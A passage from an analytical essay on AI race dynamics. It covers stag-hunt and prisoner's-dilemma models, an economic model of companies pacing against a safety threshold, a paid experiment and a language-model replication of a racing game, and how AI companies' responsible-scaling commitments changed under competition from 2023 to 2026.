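Carlsmith doesn't assign values to these worlds, but doing so makes the argument easier to check. Suppose your own world is worth 1 to you, your rival's world v, extinction 0, and the shared world the midpoint, (1 + v)/2. If your rival holds back, rushing is worth 0.5 to you and holding back is worth 0.9 × (1 + v)/2. Holding back is therefore better if v is more than about 0.11, which means you think your rival's world would be more than about a ninth as good as yours.

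If your rival rushes, rushing is the better choice for you too. Suppose you are equally likely to finish first if you both rush, and that your own world is worth 1 to you and your rival's is worth v. Rushing then gives you a 25 per cent chance of your own world and a 20 per cent chance of your rival's, which is worth 0.25 + 0.2v. Holding back is worth only 0.4v. Rushing is better even if you value both worlds equally, because you think you are the safer builder.

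The table gives the values when v is 0.5 and your rival sees everything the same way you do, so it too thinks it is the safer builder. Your value is listed first.

| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | 0.675, 0.675 | 0.2, 0.5 |
| **You rush** | 0.5, 0.2 | 0.35, 0.35 |

This is a stag hunt. A country does best to hold back if it thinks there is more than a 46 per cent chance that its rival will. That figure falls to about 23 per cent if v is 0.8 and rises to 84 per cent if v is 0.2, so a country needs less trust if it finds its rival's values more acceptable. Carlsmith warns, as Kant did, that a pessimistic prediction can be self-fulfilling here. If each side announces that the other will obviously cheat, both will probably rush.

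Carlsmith also mentions a case in which holding back is best whatever the rival does. In the table, only the winner's AI can cause extinction. Suppose instead that either country's AI could, and that the two systems fail independently. If both countries rush, the chance that both systems are safe is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 per cent. Rushing against a rival that rushes is then worth 0.15, less than the 0.2 from staying out.

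A philosophy teacher's 2026 blog post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, offers a simpler rule. It assigns a value of 0 to a world in which nobody builds the AI. A developer whose rival pauses then gains by building only if the chance of doom is below W/(W + D), where W is how good winning would be and D is how bad doom would be. If W and D are equal, the cutoff is 50 per cent. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the cutoff is 10 per cent, and if it is ninety-nine times as bad, 1 per cent. Above the cutoff, the race is a stag hunt, in which each developer does better to pause if its rival also pauses.

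This formula doesn't include how bad losing would be, so fear of a rival's victory can't by itself turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. But it does mean each side needs more trust that the other will pause. Suppose the chance of doom is 20 per cent, winning is worth 1, losing −1 and doom −9. Each side should pause if it thinks the other is more than 44 per cent likely to do so. If losing is worth −3 instead, the threshold rises to 62 per cent.

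Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, apply similar reasoning to the United States. They argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, the usual reason for racing, then a race would also be extremely dangerous, partly because a rival might go to war to prevent that advantage. They call this a trust dilemma. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, likewise finds that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest.

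### How disbelief or hatred breaks the stag hunt

In Carlsmith's example, a country that thinks its rival's world would be worth less than a ninth of its own will rush even if the rival holds back. If both countries think this, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both would still prefer mutual restraint, so a treaty with penalties could help them. But if v is below −0.8 for a country, so that it thinks the rival's world would be nearly as bad as its own would be good, it would rather both countries rushed, and no treaty that treats the two sides equally would appeal to it.

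Doubt about the danger has much the same effect. If you think the three risks are a tenth as large, at 5, 6 and 1 per cent, you should match your rival's restraint only if v is above 0.92. Someone who sees no risk will always rush and gains nothing from an agreement, since an even race and mutual restraint are then worth the same, and restraint takes longer.

One player who doesn't fully believe in the danger can ruin the outcome for both. A country that does, facing such a rival, gets a payoff of 0.2 by holding back and 0.35 by rushing, so it rushes too. Similarly, a single determined attacker can set off a war among a hundred otherwise peaceful people. Carlsmith thinks this is worse than an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, in which both players would at least like a way out.

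A reader of the blog post pointed out that leaders may have personal reasons to hurry. Someone who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might expect to die during a long pause. If that made winning as good for them as doom would be bad, they would build at any risk below 50 per cent, even against a rival that had paused. The stag hunt is a structural explanation, but it depends on what the people in charge believe and want, so a change of leaders could turn a stag hunt between two countries into a prisoner's dilemma.

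### Two companies and a rising safety threshold

Carlsmith's countries each make a single choice, but real companies can speed up or slow down at any time and respond to one another. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), by the economists Fudenberg and Koh, models two companies that do this. They care only about profit, and no government intervenes. The model has these parts:

- At every moment, each company chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Its capability is the total progress it has made.
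- A safety threshold marks how capable an AI people know how to handle. It rises at a steady rate g, which is slower than a racing company's progress.
- While the more capable company is above the threshold, a disaster can happen at any moment, at a rate of λ a year. It ends both companies' profits for good. At or below the threshold there is no risk.
- A company's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β.
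- The companies discount future profits at a rate r.

Pacing is the mild form of capability restraint, and here it means keeping exactly to the safety threshold by advancing at speed g. Suppose both companies start at the threshold with a profit of 1 a year. If they pace together, each one's own progress raises its profit and its rival's progress lowers it, so profits grow at the rate g(α − β). A profit that starts at 1 and grows at a steady rate is worth 1 divided by the discount rate minus the growth rate. Pacing is therefore worth

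1 / (r − g(α − β))

If the companies race together, profits grow faster, at the rate α − β. But they may now lose everything. If the risk is the same at any distance above the threshold, it works like an addition of λ to the discount rate, so racing is worth

1 / (r + λ − (α − β))

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when the number under its line is no larger. The r on each side cancels, which leaves

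λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the extra profit growth from racing, and λ is the yearly risk from racing. For example, if α is 0.3, β is 0.1, g is 0.5 and r is 0.25, profits grow by 20 per cent a year if the companies race and 10 per cent if they pace. Pacing is therefore worth more when the risk is above 10 per cent a year. Pacing is worth 6.7 times the starting annual profit. Racing is worth 10 times that profit if the risk is 5 per cent, but 5 times if the risk is 15 per cent.

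Self-interest alone would lead these companies to pace if the risk were high enough, but a 10 per cent yearly risk of disaster is a frighteningly high threshold. It is that high partly because the companies count a disaster only as lost profit. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies would pace more readily if they also cared about the harm to everyone else. In the example, if each company counted that harm as a loss of 20 times its starting annual profit, it would value racing and pacing equally at a risk of 5 per cent.

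### What the two companies would actually do

Two companies can both prefer pacing together and still end up racing, so Fudenberg and Koh also worked out when each pattern is an equilibrium. They found three ranges of risk.

| Yearly risk above the threshold | In the example | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 10 per cent | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | 10 to 15 per cent | Racing and pacing |
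| Above (1 − g)α | Above 15 per cent | Pacing only |

The lower cutoff is the same as before, but there is now an additional reason for it. A company that races gets at least as much as it would from a joint race, whatever its rival does, so an agreement to pace can't last if a joint race is worth more than pacing.

The upper cutoff is the level of risk above which a leading company should slow down even if its rival keeps racing. By slowing down to the threshold, the leader avoids the risk λ for as long as it stays ahead, but gives up growth in its own profit of (1 − g)α, or 15 per cent a year in the example. The rival's progress hurts the leader equally whether or not it slows down, so the leader slows down only if the risk is above 15 per cent.

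Between the cutoffs, the companies are in something like a stag hunt. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up about 1.5 per cent worse off than if it had raced. That small loss is enough to keep two purely profit-seeking companies in a race that both would like to end.

The companies can pace without punishing each other. The company behind races to catch up while the leader waits at the threshold, and once they are level, both keep to the threshold. Carlsmith calls the leader's waiting "burning a lead" because the leader uses up its advantage on safety. The companies can also use the trigger strategy described earlier, in which they pace until one of them breaks the pattern and then race permanently.

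Even at high risk, the companies pace only if they start near enough to the threshold. If AI is already well above it, pacing would require them to stop and wait for safety to catch up. While they wait they gain nothing, and the risk continues because their existing systems are still dangerous. With the figures above and a risk of 20 per cent a year, two evenly matched companies would wait if safety was less than about two years behind, and race if it was further behind. A company is therefore more likely to accept restraint before it has built systems far beyond what anyone can control.

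Fudenberg and Koh also find that faster progress in safety favours pacing. Better safety makes a race less dangerous, but it also lets pacing companies advance faster, so they have less to gain by racing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the cutoffs fall from 10 and 15 per cent to 4 and 6 per cent.

Companies that cooperate won't necessarily choose the safest option. For some parameter values, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which companies earn more by taking turns developing AI above the threshold than they would by pacing. This benefits shareholders but exposes everyone else to a risk that pacing would have avoided.

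### Progress that rivals can't see

A company can respond to its rival only if it knows what the rival is doing, but AI companies often use models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh added a delay of L years before a new model becomes visible and starts to affect profits and risk. A company that secretly races during that time builds a lead of (1 − g) × L. Its rival can't close the gap later, because both will then be racing at full speed.

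When the risk is low, the companies race however short the delay, and when it is high enough, they can keep pacing however long the delay. In between, they can keep pacing only if the delay is short. With the figures above, the longest delay that allows pacing is about three years at a risk of 12 per cent and eight months at 10.5 per cent. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could benefit from letting outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, track their internal progress.

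Armstrong and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, since knowledge makes the teams in their model more reckless. The results differ because those teams can use knowledge only to decide how many safety precautions to skip, whereas the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can use it to check that a rival is still holding back. Inspections are therefore more promising early in a race, while there is time to respond, than near the end, when two rivals are nearly equal.

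Progress in algorithms is especially hard to check. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, someone with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power could catch up in a little over two years, and someone with a hundredth in about four and a half. Research would probably slow down during a pause, but Carlsmith still thinks limits on computing power could support a pause of only a few years, and probably not of decades. He also worries that countries that agreed to limit their chips might continue the race in algorithms.

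### How restraint can do harm

Carlsmith favours preparing to slow down, and says that people who rule it out even when survival requires it are in effect saying "our plan is to die". But he also describes several ways slowing down could make things worse, so it isn't automatically the responsible choice.

Delaying AI leaves people exposed to other dangers in the meantime. About 0.75 per cent of the world's population dies each year, and Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at around 0.1 per cent. If a safe superintelligence would end both, another year's delay would still be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from AI by about 0.1 percentage points, for someone concerned with humanity's survival, or about 1 point, for someone concerned with people alive today. Carlsmith thinks the first few years of a pause would easily achieve this. His figures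 are a good argument against waiting for complete proof of safety, because the last small reductions in risk could take decades.

Carlsmith is most concerned about the concentration of power. Within one country, a regulator that builds no aeroplanes can approve those of competing companies, but rival countries have no neutral regulator. Inspectors may need to see an AI system's most valuable secrets to judge whether it is safe, and each country will suspect the other's inspectors of stealing them. The countries might avoid this problem by merging their work into a single project, or one country might become strong enough to impose limits on all the others. Either arrangement could give very few people enormous power, though Carlsmith points out that an unrestrained race could do so too.

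Restraint could also give authoritarian states a lasting advantage if democracies slow down alone, or if an agreement gives authoritarian states time to catch up. A pause can create an "overhang" of unused progress that arrives all at once when the pause ends, before society has had time to adapt. A badly designed limit might provoke a backlash without making anyone safer.

Most of these drawbacks arise when hostile countries try to slow down together. Two companies under the same government could slow down without merging or showing each other their secrets, as long as both trusted the regulator. Carlsmith's warnings therefore count less against domestic rules than against a world authority, though a country that restrains its own companies still has to worry about foreign ones.

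### The case for expecting failure anyway

Other writers think cooperation will fail however favourable the numbers are. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that coordination fails for structural reasons when several independent parties face a prisoner's dilemma and agreements between them are hard to enforce. Dasdan thinks AI development fits this description and is harder to coordinate on than nuclear weapons were. As an example of competition overriding restraint, he cites the war between Russia and Ukraine, in which each side went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite international talks about controlling such weapons.

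This assumes what is in dispute. If a developer would rather hold back when its rivals do, the race isn't a prisoner's dilemma and doesn't fit Dasdan's description. The drone war is also a weak test, because the two countries were already fighting and building another thousand drones didn't put the builder at risk of destruction. An army that thought its drones might kill its own population would have had a reason to stop.

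A more serious objection is that an AI race may end with one side winning for good. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in the post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, argued in 2024 that a lead of a few months could become permanent, so each side would be too tempted to break an agreement. The commentator Hunter Ash adds that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, whereas building a superintelligence and using it are the same act. The other side would therefore discover any cheating too late to retaliate.

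Fudenberg and Koh's argument has a gap because it assumes that neither company can ever win outright, so there is always time to catch up or retaliate. If a company could end the competition by secretly speeding up, the threat of racing later would deter nobody. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* found that, under most assumptions, races are at least as dangerous when a small lead counts for more.

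But building the AI is still risky even if the first to build it wins outright. Carlsmith gives an example of such a race in which each side still prefers to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same. Ash says that deterrence works only if the chance of doom is well above 50 per cent, but that is true only for someone who thinks winning would be at least as good as doom would be bad. Aschenbrenner and Ash do show that trust between the sides has to be established in advance, through inspections that catch a rush to build the AI before it succeeds.

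### What the models leave out

Fudenberg and Koh treat each company as a single decision-maker that cares about its profits indefinitely, but managers leave. In the example with constant risk, a manager's shorter horizon doesn't change whether pacing together is better than racing together, because it cuts the gains and the dangers of racing alike. It matters a lot if the danger grows as AI gets further ahead of safety. Suppose the yearly risk starts at zero and rises by 5 percentage points with each year of racing. With the other figures unchanged, an owner who stays for good values pacing at 6.7 and racing at 4.7. But for the first four years, the faster growth in profit more than makes up for the risk so far, so a manager who is paid out of profits and will leave within that time does better by racing.

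The remedy in that case would be to change how companies pay managers, for example by holding back part of their pay for ten years. This would not slow down an owner who is in a hurry for other reasons.

There are also more than two companies, which matters for the same reason as in the stag hunt with six partners. If a company has four rivals, any one of which could spoil the outcome, and each is independently 80 per cent likely to hold back, the chance that all four do is only 41 per cent, below the 46 per cent needed in Carlsmith's example with v at 0.5. A law that bound all five companies would remove this problem even if none of them became more trustworthy.

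Finally, the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model agree on how large the risk is and where the safety threshold lies, but real developers don't. Suppose one company thinks the risk once AI is above the threshold is 12 per cent a year, and the other thinks it is 6. With the figures above, the doubtful company will race whatever its rival does. The worried company would prefer both to pace, but a 12 per cent risk isn't enough to make it slow down while its rival races, so it races too. Stopping alone wouldn't reduce the danger, because its rival would keep pushing AI further above the threshold. If convincing evidence raised the doubtful company's estimate to 12 per cent, pacing would become possible, though the companies would still have to agree on where the threshold was.

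## An experiment in which people raced to build AI

Models of AI races assume that developers work out which choice benefits them most and then make it. To find out what people do, Fernández Domingos and Han turned one such model into a game and paid people to play it (*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 2026). The project began in 2023. According to Teesside University's *An empirical study of safe development behaviours*, researchers had used paid experiments to study climate change, but never AI risks.

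### The rules of the race

The researchers recruited 471 people online, and 340 of them finished. After passing a short test of the rules, each player was paired at random with an anonymous stranger. Each player ran a company in a race for "technological supremacy", and the instructions didn't mention AI.

In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same moment. Safe moved a company forward 1 step and Unsafe moved it 1.5. The choices also earned each player some units of money straight away:

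| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **You play Safe** | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| **You play Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. From then on it had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, which makes nine rounds on average. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 units, and players who tied got 50 each.

Playing Unsafe was better in every round, but it exposed the winner to a possible setback that wiped out all their earnings from the race. The probability of the setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who had played Unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 20 per cent chance of losing everything. The loser never faced this risk and kept whatever they had earned round by round.

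### What careful and reckless pairs could expect

Two players who always play Safe tie, so each gets 50 units for half the prize plus 1 unit in each of nine rounds, or 59 in total. Two who always play Unsafe each get 50 plus 18, or 68, if they avoid the setback, so each player's expected payoff is 68 × (1 − risk).

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
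|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60 per cent | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90 per cent | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

Players do better when both are reckless than when both are careful only if the maximum risk is below 1 − 59/68, or about 13 per cent. At 10 per cent there is no dilemma, because both players do better by being reckless. At 60 and 90 per cent, players who had to pick one option for the whole race would be in a stag hunt. They would be in a prisoner's dilemma if the maximum risk were between about 13 and 52 per cent, a range the experiment didn't cover.

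Players could switch at any time, which makes mutual safety fragile. Suppose your rival plays Safe for all nine rounds and you play Unsafe just once. You finish half a step ahead and take the whole prize. Even in the 90 per cent group, your chance of a setback is only 10 per cent, so you expect about 99 units instead of 59. Playing Safe regardless of what your rival does is therefore a poor strategy in this game, however high the risk.

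### What the players did

The main analysis covers 338 people and the 2,888 decisions they made from the second round onwards. People in the 10 per cent group played Unsafe 64.0 per cent of the time on average, compared with 55.8 per cent in the 60 per cent group and 56.4 per cent in the 90 per cent group.

Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their main predictions before collecting any data. They expected people to play Safe more often at 90 per cent risk than at 60. They based this on an earlier model from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). In that model, when careless companies are 1.5 times as fast as careful ones and the prize is close, carelessness spreads unless the risk is above about 78 per cent. They also expected people's attitudes to risk to predict their choices. To measure those attitudes, they had each player pick one of six gambles before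 the race, ranging from a certain 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70.

The data supported neither prediction. The lack of difference between the 60 and 90 per cent groups is especially odd, because a pair who always raced could expect 27 units each in one and only 7 in the other.

Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 per cent group after seeing these results. Its players were more reckless, as expected from the payoffs. But 69 per cent of them were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent group and 43 per cent in the 90 per cent group. Once the analysis controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically clear.

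The researchers then searched the same data for other patterns. Patterns found this way are weaker evidence than a successful prediction, since anyone who looks for enough of them will find some by chance. The clearest was that people tended to play Unsafe after their rival had done so. In a simple version of the analysis, the odds of playing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move as after a Safe one. Someone with an even chance of playing Unsafe after a rival's Safe move would have a 70 per cent chance after an Unsafe one.

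The effect was weaker in the preregistered type of analysis, which allowed some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. But because players were paired at random, two who behaved alike had probably become alike by playing each other. The data make it hard to tell which player started the shared behavior.

The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had played Safe, being a full step behind raised the odds of playing Unsafe by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out each player's opening move. Among people who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, those who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to play Unsafe again.

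*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the choices with a different method. The rival's last move accounted for 48 per cent of the predictive weight, and the gap between the players for only 14 per cent. Even with all the information, the predictions were little better than guesses, so most of what people did remains unexplained.

### A model with four strategies

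To interpret the results, Fernández Domingos and Han built a model with four kinds of player:

- Always Safe.
- Always Unsafe.
- Conditionally Safe, who starts with Safe and then copies the rival's previous move.
- Conditionally Antisocial Safe, who starts with Unsafe and then copies the rival's previous move.

A simulated population of 100 plays the race. Its members tend to copy whoever earns more, and occasionally switch strategy at random. When they copy success reliably, Always Unsafe takes over at 10 per cent risk, the strategy of opening with Unsafe and then copying takes over at 60 per cent, and Conditionally Safe at 90 per cent.

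Conditionally Safe wins at 90 per cent because it comes second to a rival who always races. It falls half a step behind in the first round and never catches up, so it never wins the prize but never risks the setback either. Over nine rounds it collects 0.6 + 8 × 2, or 16.6 units, whereas matching the rival from the start would bring an expected 6.8. At 60 per cent, matching the rival is worth 27.2, which makes it better than coming second. Always Safe never takes over, because a single Unsafe move is enough to beat it.

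This version of the model fits people's behaviour badly. According to Pham and colleagues' reconstruction, it predicts 99, 98 and 2 per cent Unsafe play at the three risk levels. To get near the real figures, Fernández Domingos and Han had to make copying depend only weakly on earnings and make random switching frequent. In the best-fitting version, a player who compares himself with someone earning 50 units more has a 62 per cent chance of copying them, compared with 50 per cent if the choice were a coin toss.

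That much noise makes the good fit less impressive. If all four strategies were equally common, half of all moves would be Unsafe, which is close to the share people chose at 60 and 90 per cent. The model shows how copying a rival can keep recklessness going, but it is weak evidence that the players used these particular strategies.

### Reckless people or a reckless situation

People who chose bolder gambles were no more likely to play Unsafe, which counts against the simple explanation that races go badly because the people in them enjoy risk. But character may well have mattered in ways the gambles didn't measure, since a choice among six gambles captures only a small part of it. Within each risk group, some people hardly ever played Unsafe and others almost always did. A player's opening move, made before the rival had done anything, also helped to predict later moves.

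The evidence for blaming the situation is also incomplete. Every player had a rival, so the experiment had no comparison group of people developing a technology alone. Competitive pressure may have made the players reckless, or they may have preferred earning 2.4 units to earning 1. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent was a large change to the situation, but it had no visible effect on behaviour.

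The best-supported conclusion is that recklessness spreads from one rival to the other. If so, preventing the first careless move also prevents the careless moves made in response. Fernández Domingos and Han recommend transparency, monitoring and credible commitments to safety. But transparency alone may not achieve much. These players could see every move their rival had made, far more than real companies can see, and they still played Unsafe more often than not. They could not talk to each other or fine a cheat, whereas players in some of the earlier cooperation experiments could.

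### Language models in the same race

In August 2026 Pham and colleagues, who include Fernández Domingos and Han, reported what happened when seven language models played the game, each racing against itself. The table gives the share of Unsafe moves in the first five rounds, averaged over the three risk levels.

| Player | Unsafe moves |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17 per cent |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22 per cent |
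| Claude Opus 5 | 33 per cent |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54 per cent |
| People | 56 per cent |
| Three Gemini models | 73 to 83 per cent |

The rules allowed players to be cautious, as GPT-5-nano was when it played Safe about five times out of six. Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe almost every time at 10 per cent risk and almost never at the higher levels. That is the best policy for two players who can be sure they will act alike, which is usually true of two copies of one model but not of two human strangers.

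Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races between three, four or five companies. With three, four and five companies respectively, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16.2, 26.8 and 21.9 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 83.7, 87.0 and 84.0 per cent of the time. Neither model's rate rose steadily, although Han and colleagues had predicted that extra rivals would make a short race more dangerous. This is a poor test of the prediction, because adding companies also changed the payoffs. If every company plays Safe, each loses 0.2 units a round in a five-company race but would gain 1 in a two-company race.

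Changing a model's instructions from the most cautious description of its company's executive to the most daring raised its Unsafe play by between 50.5 and 98.3 percentage points. Among people, attitude to risk had almost no correlation with Unsafe play (−0.015). The two figures measure different things, because the first is the effect of an instruction and the second is a correlation with a personal trait.

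It isn't clear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this thoroughly on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model outside the main comparison. It recalled the rules correctly 97.4 per cent of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 16.7 per cent. So the races are weak evidence about how companies would behave. But they suggest that if companies delegate such decisions to AI agents, the outcome will depend a good deal on which model they use and what they tell it.

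### Small stakes, private risk and ordinary players

The 100-unit prize was worth £2, and no player could earn more than £5 on top of a fixed payment of £2. In the 90 per cent group, two careful players could expect £1.18 each, and two reckless players about 14p each. Someone might happily give up a pound for a more exciting game and still be careful when a company or other people's lives were at stake.

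The setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone. If a single disaster, with the same 90 per cent chance, took both players' earnings, someone who stayed half a step behind a reckless rival would expect 1.7 units instead of 16.6. They would do better to keep level and expect 6.8, because holding back does not protect a player whose rival carries on. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a 2026 model in which firms may race for this reason even when they expect racing to leave them worse off. In Han and colleagues' model, sharing the risk between rivals made little difference in a short race and slightly increased carelessness in a long one.

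Those models do not account for conscience. In this race, a setback did not hurt bystanders, so players had no reason to play Safe for other people's sake. People might take more care if it did, since many players in the earlier experiments gave up money to help strangers.

The players also weren't executives, who may behave differently. Fehr and List (2004), in *The Hidden Costs and Returns of Incentives*, compared 76 chief executives from Costa Rican coffee mills with 126 students. One player could send money to another, the experimenters tripled it, and the receiver decided how much to give back. The executives sent more and returned more than the students did, even though they were playing for ten times as much. Running a coffee mill is not much like running an AI company, but the result is a reason not to assume that executives are more selfish than other people.

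Role-playing exercises come closer to the complexity of a real race. In *Intelligence Rising*, participants play governments and AI companies that can negotiate, spy and break agreements. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 sessions. The companies usually raced, and they tended to cooperate only when a government stepped in. These lessons come from the recollections of three facilitators, without a comparison group. The racing is also unsurprising, because the designers built the game around a race. It is more revealing that the companies stressed safety to governments but often neglected it in their own work.

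## What AI companies promised and did under competition, 2023 to 2026

Unlike the players in those games, AI companies made written promises about safety before the race became so close. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of if-then commitments, in September 2023. If one of its models became able to do something dangerous, such as help an amateur make a biological weapon, the company would have to introduce stricter safeguards. The policy grouped these safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 applied to the models of the time and ASL-3 to more dangerous ones. Anthropic left the higher levels mostly undefined.

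The company promised not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did, so it would have to pause if its safety work fell behind. It hoped that other companies would copy the policy. Anthropic (2026) later reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within a few months.

### Early tests of the promises

In February 2025, members of Anthropic's safety team warned the chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were hurrying to release their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on reporting by Bloomberg, he told the team to take the time it needed. After almost a week of tests, the team decided the model was less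 capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late.

A delay of a few days is weak evidence of what the company would have done if the safeguards had needed six months. But safety staff did delay a launch when rivals and investors gave Amodei reason to hurry.

Three months later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the 2023 policy had promised to define ASL-4 by the time the company reached ASL-3, and that the current policy didn't fully define it. Anthropic replied that the 2023 text was outdated and that it had defined the capabilities that would require ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise also covered the tests that would warn of those capabilities. Anthropic had disclosed the change, but only in a marked-up document linked from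 its website. The promise would have forced Anthropic to plan its next safeguards before it needed them, so dropping it made a later retreat easier.

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would do so only if it first confirmed that the risks had changed, announced the adjustment publicly, checked that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and kept its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the framework objected to this clause in particular.

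The clause makes some sense for a single company, but the harm adds up when several companies rely on it. Suppose a careless rival's model already helps 100 people do serious harm. A second model with the same flaws might help only 10 more, because most people who want such help already have it. If four companies release models on this reasoning, the total rises to 140, even though each can truthfully say that it added little.

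### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic gave up the unconditional promise in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. It blamed "a collective action problem". It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic acknowledged that this hadn't happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

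The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company says it can't commit to following those recommendations on its own. An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations involving "highly capable" models, which could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
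|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay development and release as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' safety, and delay if necessary |
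| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table has no row for a close race against a careless rival, which is probably the most dangerous case. Anthropic partly addressed this in April. By July, version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) stated that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in cases outside the table too, without promising to do so.

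Anthropic's appendix resembles the "I will if you will" promises that Ostrom found in lasting commons. But the villagers of Törbel could check on one another by counting cows, whereas Anthropic needs strong evidence about every serious competitor. If all the companies adopted this appendix and each waited for proof about the others, they could all race without breaking their promises. Under OpenAI's clause, a careless release by a third company could also lead OpenAI to lower its requirements, which would leave Anthropic with even less evidence that its competitors were careful.

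Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models had appeared before the trials finished. Second, governments had moved slowly and become more interested in economic growth than in safety. Third, one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards by itself. The research organisation RAND judged that nobody could yet protect a model from the most capable state hackers, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

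Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but that this would have betrayed the spirit of the policy. Instead, it took on new duties to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, obtain outside reviews in some circumstances, and grade itself publicly on a list of safety goals.

The case against Anthropic is that a promise to pause unilaterally matters only when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before that happened. Hobbes held that a fear excuses breaking a promise only if its cause arose after the promise was made. Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had rivals, and it already suspected that one company couldn't manage the later safeguards alone, so rivalry is a poor excuse by his standard. Anthropic has a better excuse in that the government help it had hoped for didn't come.

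The record also fits Hume's view well, since he would have expected developers to move their thresholds as they approached them. Anthropic revised its definition of the threshold for automated research in April and again in July, after finding it hard to define precisely. But a developer who was honestly learning how to measure a new danger might do the same.

In its defence, Anthropic had always described the policy as a living document, and it announced and explained the change. A modest promise that a company keeps may also do more good than an ambitious one that it abandons in a crisis. Still, Anthropic went back on what it had said, which gives people reason to wonder whether it would keep its later promises if competition grew closer.

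### The turn towards slowing down

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement about the danger that AI would soon automate AI research. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that each company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing progress. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and that it asked for the ability to slow down later rather than an immediate slowdown.

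John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed partly to establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. That knowledge matters in a stag hunt, and a public list of names is an easy way to spread it. But the signatures didn't oblige any company to do anything.

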